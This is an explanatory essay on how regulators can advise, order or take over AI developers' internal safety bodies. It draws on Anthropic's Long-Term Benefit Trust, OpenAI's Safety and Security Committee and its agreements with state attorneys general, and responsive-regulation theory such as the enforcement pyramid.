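# How regulators can intervene in an AI developer's internal safety committee or board

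## Internal safety bodies and how a regulator can act on them

An internal safety body is a committee or board with a formal role in an AI developer's safety decisions. Some are part of the company, and others are part of the nonprofit or trust that controls it. Members review evidence of what a new model could do and, depending on the company, advise on its release, approve it or block it. Developers have mostly designed these bodies themselves, so the company under review has usually set the rules on who joins and how binding the body's decisions are.

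A regulator, meaning a government agency or official with legal powers over the company, can act on such a body in three ways. It can send a recommendation, which is formal advice that the recipient may lawfully decline. It can issue an order, which the recipient must obey. Or it can take over the body by replacing its members, appointing someone with a deciding vote, or exercising the body's powers itself. People disagree about whether having the power to take over helps a regulator get its recommendations followed if it rarely or never uses that power. The answer depends partly on the body's own powers, because a regulator that takes over an advisory committee gains only the power to advise.

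### Who fills the seats and what the body can decide

Every company has a board of directors, which could oversee safety. By default, stockholders elect and remove the directors, who choose and supervise the chief executive. A board can delegate safety oversight to a committee of its own members. Managers can also set up a review committee of employees, well below the board. At a few developers, a nonprofit or trust sits above the company's board. Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board.

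Those who appoint the members of a safety committee or board can often remove them too. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe a trade-off between internal and outside boards. Employees on an internal committee quickly learn what is happening at the company, but senior managers can disband the committee, and its members have little protection if they argue for something unwelcome. An outside board under contract is more independent but slower to learn the facts. Its decisions can bind the company, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring one is liability for breach of contract. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts rather than AI model releases.

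An advisory body gives its opinion to managers, who then decide whether to release a model. An approving body has to agree before the release can happen. A veto is weaker in practice than approval because the release goes ahead unless the members act in time. A regulator can therefore delay a release by a month by persuading an approving body to wait that long, but if a body with only a veto waits, the model can be released anyway.

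Internal safety bodies can also collapse or be shut down. Nine members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them, which effectively ended the board. Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, amid protests over two of its members. A regulator whose plan depends on a committee should first find out who can abolish it.

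### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust works mainly by appointing directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and control its Class T shares, a special class that carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*; a later Anthropic announcement added that they consult the company when doing so. Under the original plan, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, rising in stages to three. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, Class T directors make up a majority of the authorised seats. The company completed that listing in November, according to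 Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

A group that holds a majority of a board's authorised seats can lose its majority of sitting directors when one seat is empty. Anthropic announced that the Trust's directors had become the majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined its board. One of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. On 7 October the forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three Trust directors out of six, with Anthropic's chief executive breaking ties. The vacancy had given the casting vote to the executive whom the board is meant to supervise.

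The Trust has no general power to approve releases. It also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes from the prospectus. It does have a role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, under which the company publishes reports on the dangers of its models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, required both the board and the Trust to approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rested partly on marginal risk, roughly the argument that the model adds little to existing dangers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this among the extra commitments for special cases. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, and required regular briefings for the trustees.

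The Trust appoints, advises, and in one situation approves, but these powers have different bases. The right to elect directors is in the company's charter, while the approval role came from a policy that the company often rewrites. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists five versions between February and July of that year. Separately, the board has its own safety and risk committee. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

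Stockholders can change the Trust as well. The original design let a sufficiently large supermajority of them alter it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rose as the Trust gained seats. loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must lie in the trust agreement, which was not public. After the prospectus came out, the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. (Under the prospectus the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, through a single special share.)

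The Trust is therefore hard for a regulator to use when it needs to act quickly. New trustees would have to replace directors, and the new directors would have to vote, before any of this affected a model due for release the following week. The board, or its safety and risk committee, is much more directly involved in the release decision.

### Review committees at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee was a more modest body when Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023. It oversaw the company's human rights policy and had played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It seemed to consist of employees with other jobs rather than a permanent team. Microsoft's AI ethics committee, AETHER, had about 20 members, advised the company's leadership, and regularly invited engineers into its working groups.

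Both descriptions are three years old, and either company may have reorganised since, but they still illustrate a common type of internal committee. The company decides who sits on it, what it discusses and whether it continues to exist. Its members know a lot about the model but have little power to refuse anything, so a regulator that addresses a recommendation to the committee would probably want to send a copy to whoever the members report to.

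### What counts as deliberation

Suppose a developer's five-member safety committee must approve the release of a new model, which the company told the press three weeks ago would launch this coming Monday. The committee meets on Thursday morning, and its members received the 140-page safety report at eleven the night before. The head of research presents the report for twenty minutes, the chair asks for objections, and nobody has any. The minutes record "release approved".

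The committee has used its formal power without deliberating. To deliberate is to really consider a decision. The four signs of deliberation are adequate information and time, voiced dissent, recorded reasons, and an outcome that could have changed.

A regulator can most easily check whether committee members had enough time to review the material. A member who receives 140 pages the night before a meeting is unlikely to notice that a test is missing. Notice periods help. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board required eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and, except in an imminent emergency, two days' notice for remote ones.

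Silence is harder to interpret, since five people may simply agree. But a regulator learns little from agreement about a report that nobody had time to read, and members whose careers depend on the launch have a reason to keep quiet. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want the decision challenged before it is made, by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it going through. They also want the supervisor to keep the challenger's name out of the public summary, so that a junior employee can object without being punished for it.

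The two words in the minutes do not record the committee's reasons, so neither a regulator nor next year's committee can tell which risks the members accepted or on what evidence. If the model later causes harm, nobody can tell whether the members made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly or all ignored a warning.

If a safety committee meets when refusing a launch would mean a public reversal, the real decision has probably already been made elsewhere. Whether the committee can still change the decision is the most important sign of its influence and the hardest for outsiders to see. A committee that approves everything may have no real influence, or it may work for a company that only brings it sound proposals. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. That is a better measure than counting refusals, though a company could inflate it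 with trivial changes. They also point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, so even a well-run committee can act too late if it reviews only the release.

### From asking for papers to taking over

A regulator that learned of the Thursday meeting could respond in several ways. The table lists them from mildest to strongest and assumes, as in the example, that the company cannot release the model without the committee's approval.

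| Intervention | What the regulator does | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring information | Demands the report, minutes or test results | The committee |
| Observing meetings | Attends without a vote | The committee |
| Recommending | Gives formal advice | The committee, which may decline in silence |
| Recommending with a duty to respond | Gives advice that the committee must answer with reasons | The committee, which may still decline |
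| Ordering | Dictates a procedure or an outcome | The committee, if the order concerns procedure; the regulator, if it concerns the release |
| Removing or appointing members | Changes some seats and leaves the other members in control | The committee, with its new membership |
| Takeover | Replaces the controlling members, appoints someone with a deciding vote, or uses the committee's powers itself | The regulator or its appointees |

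If the committee had only an advisory role, managers would keep the decision in every row of the table, unless the regulator gave its orders to the managers rather than the committee.

Mild measures, such as reading a committee's minutes or sending an observer to its meetings, can change members' behaviour before anyone gives advice. Members who expect an official to read the minutes have a reason to keep proper ones, but also a reason to argue out their real disagreements in private before the meeting. An observer in the room could make that problem worse.

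A duty to respond legally obliges the committee to answer a recommendation with reasons, but not to accept it. This addresses the problem of empty minutes, because the committee has to give an explanation that the regulator can test against the evidence. Having to explain itself may be uncomfortable enough to make the committee reconsider. Any further effect depends on what follows a bad answer, since a committee that faces no consequence could reply with boilerplate. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, which a record provides, from accountability, which exists only if the explanation can lead to some consequence.

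Removing members does not change a decision already made unless the new committee reopens it, and it may affect how the remaining members decide. Schuett and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to remove members of an ethics board for the substance of their decisions, because the threat would destroy the board's independence. They were writing about companies, but the concern also applies to regulators, because members who fear dismissal may start guessing what the regulator wants. If the regulator takes over the committee instead, members no longer have to guess, but the regulator becomes responsible for the result, including a release that goes wrong.

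Rosenbacke and colleagues would find the top half of the table inadequate. They define control as the capacity to prevent, interrupt or constrain an action while that can still change the outcome, so the ability to warn or recommend does not qualify. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. That seems right as a description of formal power, but it understates what advice can achieve. Their preferred measure, decisions that changed after a challenge, includes cases in which nobody had to use a power to stop. People disagree about whether such changes happen without a stronger power in the background. Lawyers would call that a reserved power, one that the regulator holds but uses only if milder steps fail, and moving up to it is called escalation.

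### Advice about procedure and advice about outcome

Recommendations to the committee can be procedural, about how it decides, or substantive, about what it decides, and the two are easily confused. Recommending that the committee reconsider a release, allow ten days to read the report, or record its reasons is procedural, while recommending that it delay the release by two months is substantive.

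The regulator needs much less knowledge to give procedural advice. An official who could not evaluate any of the tests in the safety report can still see that it arrived at eleven at night. The advice also leaves the judgement with the people who know the model. Its weakness is that the committee can comply in full, meet again, write three careful pages and approve the same release. Sometimes that is the correct result, but it is difficult for an outsider to tell whether the committee really reconsidered, particularly if the Monday launch date never moved.

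Substantive advice, such as to delay a release, is easier to monitor because the regulator can check whether the committee followed it. But the regulator needs its own view of the danger and evidence to support it. If the committee goes along, nobody learns whether its members were persuaded or merely gave way. This may not matter if the regulator only wants a safer release this month, but it should matter a lot if the regulator wants a committee that can catch the next problem, which the regulator may never hear about.

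In practice, procedural and substantive recommendations overlap. A recommendation to allow ten days of reading time is procedural, but following it would delay a launch planned for Monday, so the company will see it as substantive. Orders can also be procedural or substantive, but the committee has no right to decline them.

### Acting on the body or on the product

A regulator can also regulate the model directly instead of acting on the committee. It can forbid a release until the model passes a specified test, or order a model off the market. These requirements bind the company whatever the committee thinks, and they also apply to developers that never set up a committee.

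The test is hard to write. Anthropic states in its scaling policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. A company has an interest in vague standards, so its word should not settle the matter. Still, if developers do not know what the test should be, a regulator with less access to the models will struggle to write one into a rule. Acting on the committee avoids some of this difficulty because its members can examine the particular model, but any flaws in the committee will also weaken the regulation. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate, which is closer to regulating the product.

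An order telling the committee to refuse approval for a model is a borderline case, because it initially has the same effect as banning the model. But if managers then abolished the committee, a ban would still apply, while the order would no longer bind anyone.

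## The argument that a power held in reserve makes advice effective

A regulator that can only advise a safety committee depends on the committee's goodwill. If the regulator could also take the committee over, the committee might take the same advice more seriously, even if nobody mentioned the takeover power. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known general case for this view. It argues that a regulator can rely mostly on persuasion if it has a severe sanction in reserve and a range of milder ones to use first. It also predicts that the more severe the top sanction is, the less often the regulator will have to go beyond persuasion.

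Much of their evidence came from nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and they were writing about persuading firms to obey the law. A safety committee that declines a recommendation has broken no law, so the argument is harder to apply to advice. The regulator needs a reason to escalate besides the refusal itself, such as evidence that the release is dangerous or that the committee never considered the advice.

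### Persuasion first, with sanctions behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite addressed an old dispute over whether companies obey the law because they fear punishment or because officials reason with them. They thought each side was right about some companies, and often about the same executive on different days. A regulator that always punishes will insult people who meant to comply and teach an industry to fight every case, while one that only persuades is easy to exploit. They recommended tit for tat, a strategy from game theory in which the regulator cooperates first, punishes a company that takes advantage, and forgives it as soon as it reforms.

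The punishments should come in steps. In their example of an enforcement pyramid, most activity takes place at the wide base, where officials persuade. A warning letter comes next, then civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. A company that can haggle with a regulator often gains by stalling, since even a failed negotiation postpones the expense, but that gain can disappear if stalling brings on the next sanction.

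Chester Bowles, drawing on his experience of American price controls during the Second World War, reckoned that 20% of firms would follow any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would probably comply if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures look like an administrator's impressions rather than measurements. If he was roughly right, a reserved power would mainly influence companies that are willing to comply as long as nobody else gets away with cheating. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a single defiant company could be a large part of the industry.

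### The Australian regulators that rarely used their powers

Ayres and Braithwaite use the phrase "benign big gun" for a regulator that has enormous powers but seldom uses them. The idea grew out of a study of 96 Australian agencies, *Of Manners Gentle* (Grabosky and Braithwaite, 1986). Grabosky and Braithwaite interviewed senior officials, mostly in 1984, and found that most agencies had powers of entry, search and seizure that the police might have envied, but rarely used them. About a third of the agencies had not prosecuted anyone in the previous three years.

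One group of agencies had the greatest powers but took the gentlest approach. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank, and the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could close a television station by revoking its licence. Others could stop production on an oil rig or keep a new drug off the market. These agencies rarely used such powers and rarely prosecuted. Commentators described the Tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

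This pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit regulators too timid to act. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how effective the agencies were. Grabosky and Braithwaite also suggested that agencies are gentle because they go easy on big companies and on companies they know well. None of the nine agencies that oversaw fewer than fifty companies prosecuted at all. Among agencies whose inspectors dealt regularly with the same companies, the median was 0.2 convictions per 100 staff over three years if the companies were unusually large, and 35.5 if they were not. The Reserve Bank never prosecuted the trading banks, and the researchers could not tell whether this was because the banks were powerful or because officials and bankers had close ties.

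A regulator of frontier AI would oversee a few large companies in one industry and deal with the same people repeatedly. Australian agencies in that position were gentle with the companies they regulated, whether or not this approach was effective.

### Four premises about the committee

A reserved takeover power improves a safety committee's decisions only if the committee knows about the power, believes the regulator will use it, would rather heed the advice than risk a takeover, and responds by deliberating rather than merely obeying. Ayres and Braithwaite do not set out these premises as a list, but the argument fails for a committee if any of them is false.

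Knowledge of the power is the easiest condition to secure. The regulator can cite the statute in its letter, and the company's lawyers will explain it to any committee member who doesn't know it. The power's effect depends on how strong members think it is, and they may overestimate it. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study by Keith Hawkins of British water pollution inspectors, who could expect the courts to impose only trivial fines. The inspectors instead talked about the humiliation of appearing in court and tried to make compliance seem inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in the more litigious United States, and a large AI developer can afford to test one in court.

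It is harder to make developers believe that the regulator would use its power, because a long record of not using it is ambiguous. It may mean that everyone complied or that the regulator was too timid to act, as bank supervisors have sometimes been. Gunningham (2015), in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, adds that tit for tat suits organisations that the regulator deals with often. A developer that releases several models a year might give a regulator enough occasions to show that it acts on its warnings. But a regulator that has never attempted a takeover could lose its first case, and developers might then give its advice less weight than if it had never had the power.

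A takeover that delays a product would hurt the company, but the employees on its safety committee might face only some extra work, and they could even welcome the takeover. A nursing home administrator told Braithwaite's researchers that inspections kept the owner in line: "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." A safety committee could use a regulator in the same way, by telling managers that a rushed approval might bring a takeover. The threat would then frighten the managers and strengthen the committee. This seems to me the most promising version of the argument for internal safety bodies, though it assumes that the members already wanted to be more careful.

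The weakest premise is that a threat can encourage deliberation. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate it with an imagined taxpayer called Smith, who thinks of cheating, is stopped by the thought of trouble with the tax office, and then remembers that he is an honest man. Smith never works out his chances of getting away with it, but a committee advised by company lawyers probably would. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves cite more than 50 experiments on external incentives such as rewards, surveillance and deadlines, which indicated that people often lose motivation once a reward stops. They conclude that a regulator should use the least pressure that works. Gunningham reports that tit for tat has more effect on behaviour than on attitudes, which is a problem if the regulator wants the committee to think differently.

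### What an 8% chance of takeover buys

Suppose the regulator recommends that the committee delay Monday's launch by two months. The delay would cost the developer 10, in millions of dollars, say, and would be worth 2 to it because the extra tests might catch a fault. A takeover would cost it 100. If the developer cares only about money and expects a takeover only if it refuses, then refusing saves a net 8 but risks losing 100. It therefore accepts the advice once it puts the chance of takeover above 8%. In general, it accepts when

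p > (C − B) / T

where p is the chance of takeover after a refusal, C is the cost of following the advice, B is the advice's value to the developer, and T is the cost of a takeover.

A developer may put the chance of a takeover below 8%, because several things have to happen first. It might think there is a 40% chance that the regulator decides to act, then a 50% chance that politicians back it, then a 30% chance that the courts uphold the takeover. The combined chance is 6%, so the company launches on Monday. Adding a milder sanction could change its decision. A separate 25% chance of a fine of 20 would raise the expected cost of refusing from 6 to 11, which is more than the 8 it saves.

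The threshold also moves with the circumstances:

| Change to the example | Chance of takeover needed for acceptance |
|---|---|
| No change | Above 8% |
| The advice is bad, and following it does the developer 2 of harm instead of 2 of good | Above 12% |
| A rival is about to launch, so the delay costs 30 | Above 28% |
| The committee is only advisory, so a takeover costs the developer 5 | No chance is high enough |

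A developer that puts the chance of takeover at 15% will follow the regulator's good and bad advice alike because of that threat. It can do so without reading the reasons for the advice, and without anyone on the committee forming a view about the model.

Suppose the regulator instead recommends a procedure: the committee should take ten days to read the safety report and then reconsider the launch. Real reconsideration may lead to a delay, so assume it again costs the developer 10 and is worth 2 to it. A sham, in which the members wait ten days, meet for two hours and sign reasons that the lawyers drafted beforehand, costs only 1. The developer will choose real reconsideration only if it thinks a sham has more than a 7% chance of leading to a takeover. If the regulator would take over after one in five of the shams it detected, it would have to detect more than 35% of all shams.

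If the regulator cannot tell a sham meeting from a real one, making the takeover more certain or more painful does not help, because a sham also satisfies the recommendation. The regulator would do better to find out what happened, for instance by interviewing members separately or checking whether anyone drafted the reasons before the meeting.

### Sanctions too severe to believe

A harsher sanction strengthens the threat only if the regulator remains likely enough to use it. Under the formula, doubling the cost of a takeover to 200 would halve the threshold to 4%. But if the harsher sanction made the regulator less than half as likely to act, the threat would be weaker overall. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only effective power is to put a television station off the air. The station would know that the agency could not use that power for ordinary offences.

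Scott, in *The Regulatory State and Beyond*, calls this a "broken pyramid", with a large gap between the warning and the next sanction. He thinks such a pyramid may be no better than having no formal sanctions. The usual reply is to fill the gap. For a safety committee, the regulator could start with milder measures, from demanding a reasoned answer to replacing a single member. Each is a more credible threat than an immediate takeover, although most would need a legal basis.

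Regulators need less legal authority to use publicity. Scott notes that British bodies such as the Prisons Inspectorate, which had no formal power to punish, used the media to shame organisations that broke the rules. He regards this as a makeshift solution rather than a model. It may still work with a developer that wants customers and investors to trust its safety process, since publishing a letter about advice its committee ignored could embarrass the developer enough to influence its decisions.

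### Whether threats discourage candour

Committee members who expect an official to read their minutes may already leave disagreements out of them, and the prospect of a takeover gives them a stronger reason to do so. The regulator's power to intervene would then reduce what it learns about the model. The committee might also learn less if members stopped raising doubts with each other.

Ayres and Braithwaite would reply that the regulator should be friendly and keep the threat in the background. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, mine safety directors privately told inspectors about dangers that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who acted like tough law enforcers got little information. Braithwaite also thought that some people spoke up partly because they feared punishment themselves, so a regulator that never punished anyone would hear less.

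That reply is plausible for an individual informant, but less so for a committee whose shared record could be used against it. If recorded disagreement could trigger the takeover power, members would learn to agree. They would be safer writing down their doubts if the triggers were instead missing records, concealed test results or a failure to answer.

### Baldwin and Black's criticism of escalation

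Escalation takes time, which a regulator may not have. A developer could release a dangerous model while the regulator was still waiting for an answer to its first letter. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argues that when a risk is potentially catastrophic, the right response may be to go straight to the upper levels of the enforcement pyramid. The regulator could start with a temporary order that delays the release, and use persuasion during the pause. This keeps some of the benefits of advice, but the committee is not free to ignore the regulator in the meantime.

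They also doubt that companies pay as much attention to the regulator as the theory assumes. Competition or industry culture may matter more, as in the table's example of a rival about to launch. If several regulators oversee the same company, their messages can conflict, and the company may not know whose warning to take seriously. Regulators may also lack the money, evidence or political support for the next step, and a company that knows this can wait them out. After punishing a company, a regulator may find it hard to return to friendly persuasion.

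Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated some of this, including the damage that punishment does to goodwill. Baldwin and Black note that Braithwaite later adjusted the model. The regulator still negotiates first, but its next step depends on the company's motives and competence. A well-meaning company would get more discussion, a calculating one would face deterrence, and an incompetent one might lose its licence. This is sensible, but it requires the regulator to judge motives, and a calculating developer has a strong incentive to appear well-meaning.

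Fairness is a separate worry. Baldwin and Black report Karen Yeung's objection that under responsive regulation the penalty depends on how cooperative the company is, rather than on how serious the breach was. A developer that politely accepts advice after a near-disaster could be penalized less than one that argues about a minor point. Scott suggests that regulators publish their enforcement policies, which would at least make the treatment predictable. A policy for safety committees could say that a reasoned refusal is never, by itself, a ground for escalation, because the right to decline a recommendation would otherwise be worth little.

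### Bargaining in the shadow of a higher authority

Political scientists call a similar effect the "shadow of hierarchy". Fritz Scharpf, in *Games Real Actors Play* (1997), used the phrase for negotiations between parties who know that someone above them could impose a decision. Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), applied it to industries that regulate themselves because legislators might otherwise impose rules the industries would like less.

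The higher authority can be a legislature rather than the regulator giving the advice. An AI developer might follow a recommendation from an agency with no takeover power because a public refusal could help a bill pass. This makes it harder to tell whether a reserved takeover power is the reason a company follows advice. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies that faced such a power with similar companies that did not.

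In *Agency Threats* (2011), the legal scholar Tim Wu defended regulators who use warning letters and public statements instead of binding rules. He thought such threats were most useful when an industry was changing fast and the facts were uncertain, because a formal rule made too early could lock in a mistake. AI development fits that description.

But a court may never review an informal threat, because judges usually review decisions with legal effect, and a letter that only implies one may not qualify. Ayres and Braithwaite insist that companies keep a right to appeal regulatory decisions, but a right to appeal a takeover does little for a developer that gave in to avoid one. A regulator could therefore get a delay that it had no legal power to order.

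It would help if the regulator had to put its recommendation in writing, give its evidence, and identify any power it might use if the committee refused. A court could then examine the letter, if the law let the developer challenge the recommendation before a takeover. Publishing the letter would also expose a weak case to outside criticism. But it would put public pressure on the developer before any judge had looked at the evidence, and some companies would find that worse than a fine.

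## OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general of California and Delaware

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have legal grounds for checking how it uses that power. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and usually also supervises its charities. The committee belongs to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company that builds the models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object in return for commitments that covered the committee's powers. They can ask for information, make requests and go to court, but neither gained a right to instruct the committee. Bonta went to court in November 2026 over the company's testing practices, not the committee.

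### From advice to approval

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. OpenAI (2024) said the committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Bret Taylor chaired it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was also a member, so he would help review decisions he was responsible for. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that summer, and Altman was still a member when OpenAI announced the appointment.

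In September 2024 Kolter became chair of the committee and Altman left it. The nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority in a written resolution dated 15 September, which OpenAI has not published.

Three months later OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the committee with little to do. A new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would run the business, while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan.

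In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. They probably deserve some of the credit, but Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over the same question at the time, and campaigners were petitioning both offices. In a joint letter quoted by MLex, the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce this. They also had leverage because either could have asked a court to block a transaction that OpenAI badly wanted. They lost most of that leverage when they let the transaction through.

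### The agreement with California

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the MOU on 27 October 2025. The table lists the main terms that affect the SSC (California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). "The company" here means the new public benefit corporation.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed | What the attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the company's directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests | No specific right |
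| 9 | The SSC stays in the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | A copy of the contract and of any material amendment |
| 10 | The SSC's chair is not a director of the company but can observe all its board and committee meetings | No specific right |
| 11 | The SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release that the company's risk thresholds would permit | Advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority |
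| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | No specific right |
| 18 | OpenAI makes senior people available and provides timely information | Meetings with members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, and with senior company staff every quarter |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives notice before consenting to certain structural changes | 21 days' written notice |
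| 24 | The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes | A court whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted |

Clause 8 rules out profit as a reason for a safety decision. But the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to support opposite decisions. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A director who believes this could sincerely vote for an early release to serve the mission. To prove a breach, Bonta would probably need a record of directors discussing revenue or a rival's launch date, and very brief minutes would not include that discussion.

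The scope of the approval right in clause 9 is also unclear. The MOU defines it as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders do not know what that practice was. The company may need the SSC's consent for every major release, or the committee may only have a veto. In a review of the first year, Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has never explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether the company needs approval to run a dangerous test on a model it has no immediate plans to release.

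The chair's observer role should make it harder to withhold information from him. Under clause 10, he receives whatever the company regularly gives its board and anything else the board receives about safety. However, if managers do not tell the company's board about an incident, the clause does not help him find out. The clause also covers only the chair, so the SSC's other members can sit on both boards.

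Bonta is guaranteed more time to respond to a change in the company's ownership than to a change in the SSC. Clause 19 requires 21 days' notice of a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for the nonprofit's special shares, or a headquarters move out of California. Clause 11 requires advance notice of changes to the SSC's authority, but sets no minimum period. Clause 20 lets him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions in clause 19. If he wanted a specialist to examine the safety tests for a new model, his office would have to pay.

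None of the MOU's 28 clauses lets the attorney general appoint or remove members of the SSC, attend its meetings or direct its decisions. The regular meetings in clause 18 are with people outside the committee. He could write to the SSC and recommend that it delay a model, but the MOU would not require the committee to reply.

The MOU therefore does more to preserve the committee's powers than to ensure that the committee uses them well. If the nonprofit's board wanted to make the SSC advisory again, it would have to warn Bonta first, and he could sue in San Francisco, with clauses 9 and 11 supporting his case. But if the SSC kept all its powers and approved a dangerous model after a ten-minute meeting, Bonta would have to rely on the directors' general legal duties, because the MOU sets no standard for how the committee deliberates. Clause 28, in which he "reserves all rights and waives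 none", preserves his right to do that.

### Delaware's statement of no objection

Jennings issued a separate Statement of No Objection, because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. She secured nearly the same commitments as California, including that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, that the SSC can halt releases, and that its chair stays off the company's board. Not For Private Gain compares the two documents and finds a matching Delaware paragraph for almost every substantive clause of the MOU. Only California required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and to give notice before moving them.

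The two states worded one commitment differently. California's clause 14 requires that at least one "current" nonprofit director, besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this could mean that one of the directors in office in October 2025 would have to leave the company's board. Delaware's version, as Jennings summarizes it, requires the nonprofit's board to have two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the company's board. OpenAI could satisfy that by recruiting someone new.

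Delaware gains no power to direct the SSC either. The commitments Jennings lists give her advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but no seat or vote on the committee.

### What charity law holds in reserve

Bonta's underlying authority comes from California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The Act makes him primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. It also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and the MOU identifies OpenAI's nonprofit as one of them. He can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and sue if he thinks it is not.

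California's attorney general would have to go to court to remove a director. Under section 5223 of the state's Corporations Code, he can ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and the court can bar that person from re-election for a time. The section does not tell the court to choose a successor. Section 5225 lets a court appoint a provisional director when a board has an even number of directors who are equally divided. This comes close to appointing someone with a deciding vote, but it would not help against a board that had unanimously agreed on a reckless release.

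California also wrote those two sections for nonprofits organised under its own law. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts usually apply the law of the state where a corporation was formed to disputes over the duties or removal of its directors. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its critics had raised arguments about the office's authority and the choice between Californian and Delaware law, but did not answer them in detail. The MOU settles only part of this, because it gives Bonta access to a Californian court but clause 5 applies Delaware law to the directors' duties. His position is probably strongest on the charitable assets held in California and weakest on who should sit on the board.

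Jennings would not have to argue about which state's law applies. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". But Delaware law gives directors a lot of protection. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which the attorney general brought against a charitable foundation's directors, the state's Supreme Court applied corporate law standards rather than the stricter ones for trustees. Under corporate law, directors who act loyally and inform themselves can make decisions that a judge would consider unwise.

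Delaware's removal statute is narrower than California's. Under section 225(c) of its General Corporation Law, the Court of Chancery can remove a director only after a felony conviction connected with the role or an earlier judgment for breach of the duty of loyalty. The court must also find that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. The section does not list the attorney general as an eligible applicant, so Jennings would probably have to rely on the court's broader powers over charities. Section 226 lets the court appoint a custodian, but mainly to deal with deadlock.

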